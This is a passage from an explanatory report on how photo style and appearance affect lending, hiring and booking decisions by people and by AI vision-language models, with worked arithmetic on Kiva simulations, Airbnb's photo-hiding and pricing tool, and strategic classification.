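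| People, all four tasks | 29–30% | 56–62% | 62–68% |
| People, hiring only | 14–19% | 69–71% | 68–73% |

Across the four tasks, the first edit alone raised a photo's chance of being chosen by a model by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, though Cherep and colleagues' tables don't separate the models' choices by task. People reacted about as strongly as the models, and most strongly in the hiring task, so a firm that replaced its recruiters with a model might not make style matter any more than it already does. The study's three choice experiments included 154 people, 64 of them in the one shown here.

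The effects are probably larger than a real applicant could expect. Many of the starting images were full-body shots in casual clothes, which few people would send to an employer. The edits also sometimes changed more than style. Two raters tried to match each original to its final version, and both failed on 10 of the 100 candidates, so some of the edited faces may have looked like somebody else. Because the edits were applied together, the results don't show the separate effect of a smile or a pair of glasses.

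For job candidates, a single written instruction combining the recurring changes worked slightly better than the many rounds of editing. So the features that sway these models are simple enough for a platform to list as style advice, or for applicants to discover and share.

### Making the photos alike before the choice

If a model reacts to clothes and backgrounds, a platform could remove those differences before the photos reach the model. Cherep and colleagues tested this idea, which they call image normalisation. A model listed every visible difference between two photos that was unrelated to the candidates' identity, then wrote instructions for an image editor to remove them one by one. The researchers compared one round of this process with three.

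Three rounds of standardising worked better than one, but the edited photos kept some of their advantage with both the models and people. In the hiring task, participants picked the final edit over the original 83% of the time. After three rounds, the figure was 58%, calculated from the study's regression.

The editor seems to have left some differences, although each round made the two photos more alike. The models' choices also depended more often on which photo came first, as we would expect if they had less basis for choosing.

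Standardising the photos made the polished ones more like their originals, but the editor also gave the originals some of the polish, according to measures of image similarity. The "neutral" result therefore falls between the two photos, and the same candidate could look different in each comparison.

This is a serious problem for photos of people. The instruction is to remove every difference in clothing and accessories, with no exception for religious dress. If one candidate wears a headscarf and the other doesn't, a model that followed it literally would have to take the scarf off one woman or put one on the other. Standardising only the background, lighting and crop would avoid this, but it would not remove the effects of clothes, hair and expression.

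### Reactions to the face itself

Standardising style perfectly would not remove any response the models have to sex or race. To measure that response, researchers have to change the face in a photo and keep the style the same. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started with 48 real photos of people in six occupations. They made ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and both sexes, with the same clothes, pose, expression and background.

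The models still treated the versions differently. They tended to choose men when asked which of two people earned more, often ranking white men above everyone else and Black women below everyone else. They tended to choose women when asked whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. Changing only the face could also change the salary the models recommended from a photo and a short biography, most of all for chief executives. The size and direction of the gaps varied with the model and the occupation, so no single number describes the direct part for AI judges.

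*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) used 1,505 real photos without holding style fixed. It asked eight models about hiring, legal and medical matters and recorded how often each group received an unfavourable answer, such as a refusal to interview a candidate whom the question described as qualified. On average, the rates for men and women differed by only about two percentage points. In hiring, however, one model gave unfavourable answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women, and another for 1.4% and 0.3%. Men were over four times as likely to receive one in both cases, although the study gives no margins of error.

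Khazaie and colleagues regard unsupported guessing as the bigger failure. Many of their questions, such as whether someone was a doctor or a nurse, could not be answered from the photo, and the models could reply "cannot tell". Llama 3.2 Vision guessed on 99% of these questions. It guessed about equally often for every group, so a test that measured only differences between groups in how often it guessed would have missed the problem.

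Because the photos in *FairLens* are natural, its gaps combine the models' response to sex with their response to any style that differs between the sexes. The face-only edits isolate the response to sex. If researchers ran the same models and questions on both kinds of photo, the difference between the two gaps would roughly estimate the effect of style.

Chen and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on their own edited photos with its answers on an earlier collection in which clothes and settings varied freely. For each group, they measured how far the answers about salary differed from the answers for everyone. Compared with the edited photos, this difference in the earlier collection was about 2.5 times as large for men, about 1.8 times as large for women and nearly five times as large for Black people. On education, however, the difference for Black people was only half as large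 in the earlier collection. Context can therefore widen or narrow a gap, but the two collections contain different people and scenes, so style may not explain the whole difference.

### The same style on different people

A model may also interpret the same style differently depending on the person. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, asked five small open models to guess people's occupations from 420 face photos and explain their answers. One model cited a smile as a reason to label a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. The same model cited a turban when it labelled someone a criminal, while another model cited one when it labelled someone a homemaker.

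These are single examples, and the explanations may not reflect what caused the answers. Desai and colleagues suspect that the models often make up a justification after answering. A stronger test would be to add a smile to matched photos of men and women and measure how the guesses change.

In *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles. The Results Surprised Me* (2025), Janice Gassam Asare, an organisational psychologist who blogs as janicejnice, generated images of one Black woman and one white woman, each with four hairstyles, and showed them to three AI tools. All three rated straight hair as the most professional style on the Black woman. Two image-recognition tools attached words related to intelligence to all of her styles except braids, while the third tool, Claude, rated the braids positively. The test illustrates how style might affect AI judgments, but eight images are too few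 to establish that it does.

### When does a reaction to style become a group gap?

As with people's choices, a model's response to a style creates a gap between groups only if the style is more common in one group or helps one group more. Most of these tests measure only the model's response, not how common the style is in each group.

A style's average effect on a group depends on how much it changes the models' answers for that group and how many of the group wear it. In *StylisticBias*, thick-rimmed glasses raise favourable answers by 3.3 points for young adults and 6.5 for elderly people. If 40% of each group on a site wore them, young adults would gain 1.3 points on average and elderly people 2.6, a difference of 1.3. If 20% of young adults and 60% of elderly people wore them, the gains would be 0.7 and 3.9, a difference of 3.2. The models rated elderly faces less favourably to begin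 with, so glasses would narrow the age gap in both cases.

The shares in this example are invented, because Kolli and colleagues gave every feature to every suitable face and did not record how often real people have each one. Their design is right for measuring a reaction, but it can't produce a gap between groups on its own. None of these experiments isolates the effect of smiling, the style with the best-documented difference between the sexes. Kolli and colleagues kept every expression neutral, and Cherep and colleagues added smiles together with suits and offices.

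*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) provides a test for written résumés that has no equivalent yet for photos. It draws applicants' sex, race, age, state and education from US census survey data, so these features occur together about as often as they do among real workers. It then splits the difference in AI scores between groups into a direct part, a part that runs through education and experience, and a part that runs through names and addresses. A version for profile photos would need reliable counts of who smiles, who wears glasses and who covers their hair on a given site.

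## What happens to the gap when a platform ranks by style, advises on it or hides it?

A platform whose users favour smiling profiles can show those profiles first, advise everyone to smile, or hide the photos until people have chosen. In a simulation of Kiva by Athey and colleagues, ranking by style widened the gap between women and men. Style advice made funding more equal among borrowers overall, but narrowed that gap only slightly. Airbnb did hide guests' photos, and estimates that this removed about a fifth of the gap between Black and white guests' booking rates.

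### Twice the exposure for a smile

Suppose a lending site shows each smiling profile twice as often as each unsmiling one. Count an unsmiling profile's exposure as one unit and a smiling profile's as two. If 77% of women and 33% of men smile, as the software found on Kiva, the averages are:

women: 0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × 1 = 1.77

men: 0.33 × 2 + 0.67 × 1 = 1.33

Women get a third more exposure than men, although the ranking rule never uses sex. Because the labels contain errors, the true share of women who smile could be only 63%, but women would still get 23% more exposure.

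A page has room for only so many profiles, so giving some more exposure leaves less for others. With equal numbers of women and men, each smiling borrower's exposure rises by 29% and each unsmiling borrower's falls by 35%, whether that borrower is a woman or a man.

The ranking also compounds the lenders' own preference for smiles. In the experiments with generated faces, a smile multiplied a profile's odds of being chosen over any one rival by about 1.35. If lenders are 1.35 times as likely to fund a borrower they see smiling as one they see not smiling, and the borrower's sex doesn't affect their choice, women will raise 14% more than men when all profiles get equal exposure. Doubling the exposure of smiling profiles increases that lead to 48%.

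### How a recommender learns to favour smiles

A site can end up ranking by style without anyone deciding that it should. Many sites use a recommender, software that selects what to show each user. Engineers typically train it on past choices to predict what users will choose next. If lenders have funded more smiling borrowers, a recommender trained on that funding data will tend to score smiling profiles higher, as Athey and colleagues expect.

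Retraining can make the bias stronger. In the example above, smiling borrowers would raise 2.7 times as much as unsmiling ones, because lenders see them twice as often and prefer them by a factor of 1.35. If engineers retrained the software on those totals without adjusting for exposure, it would estimate the lenders' preference at 2.7 instead of 1.35.

This can happen even when the software doesn't analyse photos. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Kiva lending page made up of rows of loans, most of them sorted by popularity. If a borrower's smile attracts lenders, the loan moves up its row, where more lenders see it.

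Recommenders can leave some borrowers with very little exposure. *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) tested recommendation methods on eight months of Kiva lending records from before the site had a recommender. In one test, loans from Oceania appeared in the recommendations a tenth as often as their share of the available loans would suggest. A photo style that lenders pass over could plausibly lose exposure in the same way, though the imbalance in this test was between regions.

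Kiva now recommends loans in search results, on its web pages and in emails to lenders. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held workshops on fairness with nine Kiva employees. One employee guessed that lenders shown three photos would tend to choose a large, clear photo of a smiling face, and said this was "not really fair". The researchers suggest that Kiva monitor the emotion conveyed in photos along with borrowers' age and gender, which could reveal whether its recommendations favour smiling borrowers.

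### A simulated lending site

Athey and colleagues compared five policies in a simulation. Each run begins with 22 campaigns, each with a sex, an age group, four style features (smile, body-shot, sunglasses and dark hair) and a score for the rest of the profile's appeal. The researchers took these scores from their experiments and matched the mix of types and styles at each level of appeal to Kiva's records.

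Simulated lenders differ a little in their tastes. Before seeing any profiles, each lender decides whether a visit is likely to be worth a fixed cost. Under the current policy, those who visit see ten campaigns chosen at random. The model scores each campaign's appeal as in the experiments, and the lender funds the one with the highest score, or nobody if not lending scores higher. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 lenders for each policy.

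They measured inequality between borrowers with the Gini coefficient. If x is the number of lenders who choose a borrower, n is the number of borrowers and x̄ is the average of x, then:

Gini = (sum of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all j and k) / (2n²x̄)

A Gini of 0 means every borrower does equally well. If three borrowers attract one lender each and a fourth attracts five, the differences between borrowers add up to 24, counting each pair twice. The Gini is then 24 / (2 × 16 × 2), or 0.375. With 22 borrowers, the highest possible value is 0.95, when one borrower gets everything.

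The researchers measured the sex gap by dividing men's share of the funding choices by their share of the pool. A result of 1 would mean no gap. If men make up 40% of the pool and receive 30% of the choices, the result is 0.75.

| Policy | What lenders see | Gini | Lenders who fund someone | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Ten campaigns at random | 0.59 | 64% | Starting point |
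| Style-based ranking | Ten campaigns, starting with those that have all four favoured features | 0.74 | Slightly more than with style advice | Wider |
| Style advice | Ten at random, with 75% take-up of the advice | Much lower | 78% | Slightly narrower |
| Guaranteed visibility for men | Up to ten men, with women in any remaining places | Slightly lower | Much fewer | Much narrower |
| Fewer rivals | Five campaigns at random | Slightly lower | Much fewer | Slightly narrower |

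Style-based ranking and style advice both increase funding because lenders see more photos they like, but ranking does it by leaving other borrowers out. If ten of the 22 campaigns shared all the funding equally and the other 12 got nothing, the Gini coefficient would already be 0.55. A ranking that only doubled the exposure of favoured profiles would probably increase inequality less.

The simulated guarantee for men is also extreme, because lenders see no women when a pool contains more than ten men. The simulated lenders prefer women, and men's photos less often have the favoured styles, so it isn't surprising that fewer lenders fund anyone. Reserving three or four places for men might narrow the gap with a smaller drop in funding, but the researchers did not test this.

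### Why style advice hardly narrows the sex gap

Style advice can reduce the difference between women's and men's photos, but lenders' preference for women remains. For example, if 75% of unsmiling borrowers start to smile, the share of women who smile rises from 77% to 94%, and the share of men from 33% to 83%. The difference shrinks from 44 percentage points to 11.

In the experiments, being male lowered a profile's appeal score by 0.385 and a smile raised it by 0.298. Women's average advantage is therefore:

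before the advice: 0.385 + 0.298 × 0.44 = 0.52

after the advice: 0.385 + 0.298 × 0.11 = 0.42

Three quarters of the difference in smiling has gone, but women's advantage has fallen by only a fifth.

The advice lowers inequality among all borrowers, as measured by the Gini coefficient, more than it narrows the gap between the sexes. Style also varies within each sex, so the advice helps unsmiling women catch up with smiling women, and unsmiling men with smiling men, which has little effect on the gap between the sexes.

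### Is the gain in funding real?

The simulated rise of 14 percentage points in the share of lenders who fund someone depends on whether a smile would persuade someone to lend who otherwise wouldn't have. The experiments didn't measure this, because participants had to choose one of two borrowers. The researchers therefore had to assume values for the appeal of not lending and the cost of a visit. If smiles only move money from one borrower to another, advising everyone to smile would make funding more equal without increasing it.

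The starting mix of styles is also doubtful, because it comes from the software's labels, which were badly wrong about sunglasses and dark hair. If the simulation used these labels, most of the borrowers advised to remove sunglasses weren't wearing any, and others were advised to darken hair that was already dark. Multiplying each feature's effect by the share of borrowers labelled as needing the change suggests that sunglasses and hair account for about 40% of the average gain in appeal.

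Dark hair is an odd choice for style advice because the experiments gave only weak evidence that people prefer it. Recommending it would mean telling grey-haired borrowers to dye their hair, which is close to telling them to look younger. Ranking by dark hair would favour younger borrowers and disadvantage fair-haired ones.

The simulated lenders are probably too similar to one another. Athey and colleagues used the standard errors of the experimental estimates to set how much lenders' tastes vary, but a standard error measures how uncertain an average is, not how much people differ. The standard error for smiles is only 0.074, so about 95% of simulated lenders have a taste for smiles between 0.15 and 0.44, and almost none dislike them. When lenders are this similar, a small improvement in the photos can lead many of them to start visiting at the same time.

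The researchers acknowledge this problem and say the simulation is informative about how the policies rank. Yet in their conclusion, they use its results to estimate that style advice could bring Kiva tens of millions of dollars a year in extra loans. Kiva funded about $188 million in 2024, so a 22% increase, as in the simulation, would be about $41 million.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Athey and colleagues say that about half of lenders visit the site, but also that 64% of arriving lenders fund someone. The 64% may refer only to lenders who decided to visit. In another table, 24% of the lenders who fund someone under the current policy like smiles more than average. In the model as described, that share should be at least half, because half of all lenders like smiles more than average and they have more reason to visit and lend.

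The simulation also lets a popular campaign attract any number of lenders. A real campaign leaves the site once it has raised its full amount, which gives the remaining borrowers a better chance.

Another assumption in the simulation is that take-up is 75% for everyone. Unequal take-up could widen a gap. According to Tech Brew's *How Airbnb failed its own anti-discrimination team*, this happened when Black hosts adopted Airbnb's pricing tool less often than white hosts. Some of the new smiles might also look forced.

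Nobody has yet tested this package of advice on real Kiva borrowers, although platforms already give similar advice. Airbnb may suggest that users centre their head in the frame, face the camera or replace a blurry photo, and users can ignore these tips. Researchers could randomly choose which borrowers see such a prompt when they upload a photo, then compare the two groups' funding. To find out whether total lending rises, they would also have to vary the advice across separate markets or periods, because the advised borrowers might only be taking lenders from the others.

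### Hiding guests' photos on Airbnb

When a platform hides photos, the people choosing can't react to the type or style the photos show. On Freelancer.com, students who saw no photos were more likely to hire the programmers with the best records. Airbnb has tried something similar with real bookings, though its hosts choose the guests.

In October 2018, Airbnb (2018) announced that hosts would see a guest's photo only after accepting the booking request, and it introduced the change gradually over the following months. Hosts can require guests to have a photo, but can't see it before they accept. If the photo doesn't show a face, a host who is uncomfortable with that can ask to cancel without penalty.

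In its 2022 six-year update on discrimination, Airbnb estimated that hiding photos had narrowed the gap in booking success between Black and white guests by less than half a percentage point, about a fifth of its size at the time. Booking success is the share of attempts to reserve a place that end in a confirmed booking. Airbnb found no statistically significant effect for other groups.

One reason for the small effect is that many hosts let guests reserve without approval, through a feature called Instant Book. According to Airbnb (2020), nearly 70% of its accommodation offered this in July 2019. Hiding photos can only affect bookings that need approval. If those were 40% of all bookings, for example, a gap that narrowed by half a point overall would have narrowed by 1.25 points among them.

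Another reason is that hosts still have other clues to race. Airbnb's *What guest details Hosts can expect prior to booking* lists the guest's first name, languages and reviews among the details hosts see before accepting. A name or language can be a strong proxy for race. Entrepreneur reported that Airbnb was testing a version in Oregon that showed only guests' initials until the booking was confirmed.

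Removing information can also make people rely more on the clues that remain. In WashU's *Study*, a university article about a field experiment with invented guests, one of the researchers argues that any information about a guest helps fight discrimination. When the guests had a negative review, hosts accepted 58.2% of those with white-sounding names and 57.4% of those with African American-sounding names, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this is better evidence for showing more reviews than for showing photos, because a review describes how a guest behaved, while a photo mainly shows what the guest looks like.

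### Did the booking gap close?

The gap shrank between 2021 and 2023, but hosts' access to photos was restricted throughout that period. The table gives the booking success rates from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024). Airbnb grouped guests by the race others might perceive from their first name and photo.

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
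| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

The gap between Black and white guests' failure rates fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) to 1.4 in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). The relative gap shrank less. Black guests' attempts failed 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 and 37% more often in 2023. Much of the narrowing in percentage points came from a fall in failures for both groups.

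Airbnb credits several changes. Two of them reduced the number of bookings lost to hosts' decisions or delays, and neither required anyone to alter or hide a photo. Some hosts had accepted instant bookings only from guests whose past hosts had all recommended them, so Airbnb relaxed its definition of a good record to let more guests use Instant Book. It also made pending requests more prominent, so fewer went unanswered.

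An outside evaluation of Airbnb's anti-discrimination policy suggests a larger effect. *Racial discrimination in online booking* (2024) used face recognition to identify the race of hosts and guests, and found that the monthly proportion of guests from ethnic minorities rose by 5% after the policy began. The effect was greater among hosts who discriminated more severely.

The two estimates measure different things. If Black guests' success rate rises by half a percentage point from about 91%, they get only about 0.5% more bookings from the same number of attempts. A 5% rise in minority guests' share would probably also require more of them to try to book. They might do so if they expected fewer refusals, but Airbnb's success rate wouldn't show this because it leaves out people who never try. The outside estimate could also include the effects of other changes to the site around the same time.

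Neither study separates reactions to guests' race from reactions to how they smiled or dressed. Hosts' photos are always visible, so the change did not address guests' preference for smiling hosts.

Hiding borrowers' photos on Kiva would remove the advantage of a smile, but it might cost borrowers money. One employee in the workshops held by Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues described photos as "the humanizing elements" that help lenders identify with a borrower. Standardising photos, as researchers have tried with images for AI judges, would keep faces visible but could remove things borrowers want to show.

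### An extra row for neglected loans

A platform can also give more exposure to profiles that are doing badly, whatever the reason. Kiva tested this in 2021. Burke and colleagues report that most loans were fully funded within four days, but that interest in the others then stayed low until their 30-day deadline approached. This was because the site promoted new loans and loans about to expire.

The team built 30 models, one for each day a loan could spend on the site, to predict whether it would fail to reach its target that day. The models used 74 measures of the loan and its traffic. Each day, the system drew 100 loans at random, giving those most likely to fail a higher chance of being picked. It then showed the 20 riskiest in a row called "Spotlighted by Kiva".

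In a 20-day trial, some visitors saw this row second on the page, while others saw a row of loans to groups of borrowers there. The spotlight row led logged-in users to add 38% more loans to their baskets than the groups row did. The increase was 126% among anonymous visitors, who added far fewer loans to begin with. The researchers found no statistically significant change in any other row, so the spotlight row doesn't seem to have taken attention from the rest of the page.

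This result is more encouraging than that of the simulated guarantee for men, which cut funding. But lenders can add a loan to a basket without funding it, and the trial compared the neglected loans with group loans, which are often larger. The row's name may also have helped, since it suggests that Kiva had picked out these borrowers. Students on Freelancer.com reacted strongly to a similar badge.

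The spotlight row could reduce the harm from lenders' style preferences without anyone having to define a good photo. If unsmiling borrowers raise money more slowly, they should appear in the row more often, and so should men. Burke and colleagues measured fairness by how long loans took to fund, not by sex or photo style, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Kiva kept the row after the trial, but the site's software chooses about ten rows from 20 and favours those from which users add the most loans. A row for neglected borrowers therefore keeps its place only as long as enough lenders add loans from it.

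## When does advice on style narrow a gap, and when does it widen it?

The Kiva simulation assumed that women and men are equally likely to follow advice to smile. On that assumption, men gain more from the advice because fewer of them smile already. But if men are much less likely than women to follow it, or gain much less from smiling, the advice can widen the gap.

### The condition

Advice raises a group's average outcome by:

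return to style × take-up × share of the group still without the style

The gap narrows if this product is larger for the group that is behind, and widens if it is larger for the group that is ahead. (If the group behind gains enough to overtake the other, a gap can open in the opposite direction.)

In Kiva's data, 23% of women and 67% of men don't smile in their photos. If 75% of the non-smilers in each group follow advice to smile, 17% of all women (0.75 × 0.23) and 50% of all men (0.75 × 0.67) start smiling. The table holds the women's rate at 75% and assumes that a smile brings in $7.3 a day, one of the mid-range estimates.

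| Men's take-up | Men who newly smile | Women's average gain | Men's average gain | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | $1.26 | $3.67 | Narrows by $2.41 |
| 40% | 27% | $1.26 | $1.96 | Narrows by $0.70 |
| 26% | 17% | $1.26 | $1.26 | Hardly changes |
| 10% | 7% | $1.26 | $0.49 | Widens by $0.77 |

Men's take-up can therefore fall to about a third of women's before the advice widens the gap. But the smile labels contain errors, and possibly only 63% of women smile. In that case, 37% of women could still start smiling, and the advice would widen the gap once men's take-up fell below about 41% of women's.

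### When a smile is worth more to one group

If women and men took up advice to smile at the same rate, the Kiva gap would widen only if a smile brought women nearly three times as much as it brought men. A difference in returns matters more when the group that gains more per smile is already ahead.

In the earlier example of a rental site, 70% of women and 40% of men smile, but a smile raises bookings only for men, by 8.7%. Smiling therefore puts men 3.5% ahead in bookings. If 75% of unsmiling hosts follow advice to smile, the shares rise to 93% of women and 85% of men. The two groups' photos become much more similar, but men's lead grows to 7.4%. The evidence that men gain more from smiling on Airbnb is fairly weak, so the example is not a forecast, but it shows why it matters to measure the gap in bookings as well as the gap in style.

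### When one person's gain is another's loss

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that a borrower's new smile increases the total amount lent. If lenders have a fixed amount to give, it can only move money from one borrower to another.

Suppose borrowers raise $100 each on average, lenders don't care about sex, and a smile makes a borrower 1.35 times as likely to attract any given lender, as in the experiments. The table shows what happens if 75% of unsmiling borrowers start to smile, with equal numbers of women and men.

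| Average amount raised | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who already smiled | $113 | $103 |
| Borrowers who start to smile | $84 | $103 |
| Borrowers who still don't smile | $84 | $76 |
| All women | $106.5 | $101.5 |
| All men | $93.5 | $98.5 |

The gap shrinks from $13 to $3, but women lose funding in the process. Borrowers who still don't smile, including those who can't because of facial paralysis, also lose 9% of their funding.

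The condition for narrowing the gap hardly changes if total demand is fixed. If 75% of unsmiling women take up the advice, men's take-up must exceed about 23%, instead of 26%, for the gap to narrow. Below that level, men as a group lose money, even though some of them followed the advice. If the new smiles attracted additional money, men as a group would still gain a little.

### The part that advice can't reach

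Even if every borrower smiled, lenders would still react to the borrower's sex. Kiva's raw gap between women and men is roughly $27 to $30 a day. If a smile adds $7.3 a day, equal smiling rates would close only about $3.2 of that gap.

A platform could go further by advising only men. If all of them smiled while women's photos stayed the same, men would gain $4.9 a day on average, but women would still be more than $20 ahead. The extra smiles would offset a little of the direct part of the gap without changing lenders' preference for women.

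### Airbnb's pricing tool

The best-documented case of unequal take-up concerns prices instead of photos. In November 2015, Airbnb introduced a free tool that automatically sets a property's nightly price. In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) studied how the tool affected the incomes of Black and white hosts.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021) followed 9,396 randomly selected properties, mostly in seven large US cities, from July 2015 to August 2017. The researchers identified hosts' race from their profile photos. Before the tool arrived, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. The two groups charged similar prices, but demand for Black hosts' properties was 20% lower.

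The 2,118 hosts who adopted the tool cut their prices by 5.7% on average, and their revenue rose by 8.6%. Black hosts benefited more because demand for their properties responded more strongly to price. According to the Rotman School of Management, Black hosts gained $13.92 a night and white hosts $5.22, which closed 71% of the gap among adopters.

But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool, and the gap across all hosts grew after its introduction. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to this difference in adoption.

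The published averages don't fully support the explanation that low take-up among Black hosts widened the gap. If their take-up was 59% of the white rate, then for every $5.22 that white hosts gained on average, Black hosts gained 0.59 × $13.92, or $8.21. On these figures alone, the overall gap should have narrowed. It may have widened because adopters' lower prices drew bookings away from hosts who still set their own prices, as a larger share of Black hosts did. Other changes on the site might also have contributed. The study is good evidence that low take-up limited the benefit to Black hosts, but weaker evidence that it caused the gap to grow.

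Tech Brew (2021) reported that it was unclear why fewer Black hosts adopted the tool. Airbnb told the outlet that the number of active US listings using it had risen by more than 50% in three years, and that the company planned to examine use by perceived race. Total use could have risen without the difference between the groups shrinking.

The tool's advice may also have suited white hosts better. The tool learned from both groups' combined data and suggested the same price whatever the host's race. Carnegie Mellon University explains that the suggested price was probably closer to the best price for white hosts because more of them used the tool. Style advice has a similar weakness if a platform works out the favoured styles from everyone's combined data, because the largest group influences the result most.

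### When changing costs one group more

One group may follow the advice less often because its members find the change harder or more expensive. Researchers study this with models of strategic classification, in which an institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and people then decide whether to change themselves to meet it.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models candidates who each start with a score between 0 and 1 and can raise it at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to every candidate, so nobody will take on a cost above 1. Raising a score costs members of group B more than members of group A. The institution wants to accept people whose original scores were high enough, but it sees only the final scores and must use one pass mark for everyone.

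With any sensible pass mark, the institution's mistakes favour group A. It may accept unqualified members of A, who can afford to raise their scores, and reject qualified members of B, who can't. Hu and colleagues give an example in which helping group B with the cost makes both groups worse off.

Original scores are spread evenly in both groups, A and B. Members of A are qualified if their original score is at least 0.4, and members of B if theirs is at least 0.3, because the score understates B's ability. Raising a score from x to y costs a member of A (8√y + y) − (8√x + x), and a member of B 12√y − 12√x. The institution wants to minimise mistakes, but also gives some weight to the cost of any subsidy. Its best plan is to pay 44% of group B's costs and raise the pass mark.

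| | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Lowest original score that gets in, group A | 0.272 | 0.400 |
| Lowest original score that gets in, group B | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| Cost to a member of B who starts at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Without the subsidy, the institution accepts every qualified member of B, along with some unqualified members of A. The subsidy benefits only the institution, which can now set a pass mark high enough to keep out the unqualified members of A without losing too many members of B. Qualified members of B with scores from 0.3 to 0.348 are now rejected. Those who get in pay more than before, because the higher pass mark adds more to their costs than the subsidy takes off.

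Hu and colleagues' safeguard is to offer the subsidy without changing the standard. If the pass mark stayed at 0.398 and the subsidy were the same, members of group B at about 0.23 or above would get in, and nothing would change for group A. The institution would then accept unqualified people from both groups, so it would have to resist the temptation to raise the mark.

A platform could run into the same problem if it paid for poorer users' photo sessions and then demanded more polished photos from everyone. The model fits smiles on Kiva less well because smiling didn't help predict repayment there, so the site has no reason to set a stricter standard to screen out people who smile only when told to.

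Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, look at what qualified people must spend to be accepted. Suppose two groups have the same features, but every change costs group B k times as much as group A. Then:

difference in average burden = (k − 1) × group A's average burden

When k is 3, qualified members of B must spend three times as much on average as qualified members of A. If A's average is $2, B's is $6, a difference of $4. If a stricter standard raises A's average to $5, B's rises to $15 and the difference grows to $10. A demand for brighter, sharper photos could have this effect if one group already owned good phones and the other had to borrow or hire them.

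A group that starts further from the standard can also bear a larger burden, even if each step is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a stricter cut-off would require more improvement from these Black borrowers on average.

Offering everyone the same help can also widen a gap. Milli and colleagues cite a study of universities that let both mothers and fathers pause the countdown to their tenure decision after having a child. The policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, while men had more time for research during the pause. Free photo sessions could have a similar problem if they were held when one group was usually working or looking after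 children.

### Smiles that look forced

Whether advice to smile narrows or widens a gap depends on how much the smiles prompted by the advice help, and they may help less than the smiles already on the site. Kiva borrowers seemed to benefit from smiles that software classed as genuine, but not from those it classed as forced.

The average takings of each group imply that the software classed about 77% of existing smiles as genuine. The share would probably be lower among people who smile only because a platform told them to. If forced smiles bring no benefit, and men and women follow the advice at equal rates, the gap still narrows unless men's new smiles look genuine less than about a third as often as women's. So forced smiles are more likely to make the advice ineffective than to make it widen the gap.

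The race of the person smiling may matter too. In one set of experiments, White participants spent less time looking at the eyes of Black faces than of White faces, and this was linked to differences in how happy they judged genuine and fake smiles to be. If lenders do the same, a genuine smile could help Black borrowers less than White borrowers.

Athey and colleagues suggest that a platform could warn borrowers when a smile is likely to look forced, so they can retake the photo before submitting it. Their own classifier is a poor basis for such warnings because it was barely better than guessing. Many people with good smiles would get the warning, and some might give up.

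### Software that misreads faces

Checking photos automatically can also introduce a new bias. A platform might use software to confirm that users have followed its advice to smile, and withhold a badge or a higher ranking from those whose photos fail. If the software often misses the smiles of one group, people in that group would have to smile more broadly than others to get the same reward.

Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, tested two commercial face-analysis services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photos of professional basketball players. She explained in The Conversation that, on average, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them as three times as contemptuous. In one pair of photos, Face++ detected that both players were smiling but gave the Black player an anger score nearly as high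 as his happiness score.

These differences remained when Rhue compared players who smiled to the same degree. With Microsoft's service, the difference appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. A slight smile might therefore be enough for a white user to pass a check but not for a Black user.

*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) notes that the test used a small set of photos and only two racial groups. The software is also now old, and anger and contempt scores don't measure whether a smile is present. A platform would need to test its own detector on its own users' photos.

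The software that labelled the Kiva photos illustrates why. It missed many smiles, and probably missed men's more often than women's. A platform using it to check photos would tell many borrowers who were already smiling to smile, probably including a larger share of smiling men than of smiling women. It would also record those men as ignoring the advice, so men's take-up would look lower than it was.

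### When AI can give everyone the style

AI photo tools make a polished photo cheaper. A user can upload a few casual pictures and get back something that looks like a professional headshot. This could help people who can't afford a photographer, but it could also make good headshots too common to set anyone apart.

In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 817 US adults headshots that were either AI-generated or taken by professional photographers, with the same people in both sets. Participants rated the AI versions as higher in quality, but on average did not find the people in them significantly more attractive or trustworthy. Telling participants that AI had made a picture lowered their opinion of its quality, but had no significant average effect on their opinion of the person.

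The tools can therefore match a professional photographer, at least in viewers' eyes. The experiment doesn't show how much someone gains by replacing a blurry selfie, the comparison that matters most for poorer users. Labels may also affect groups of viewers differently. In an exploratory analysis, Long and colleagues found that participants who said they knew little about AI thought less of both the labelled picture and the person in it, while those who said they knew more thought better of both.

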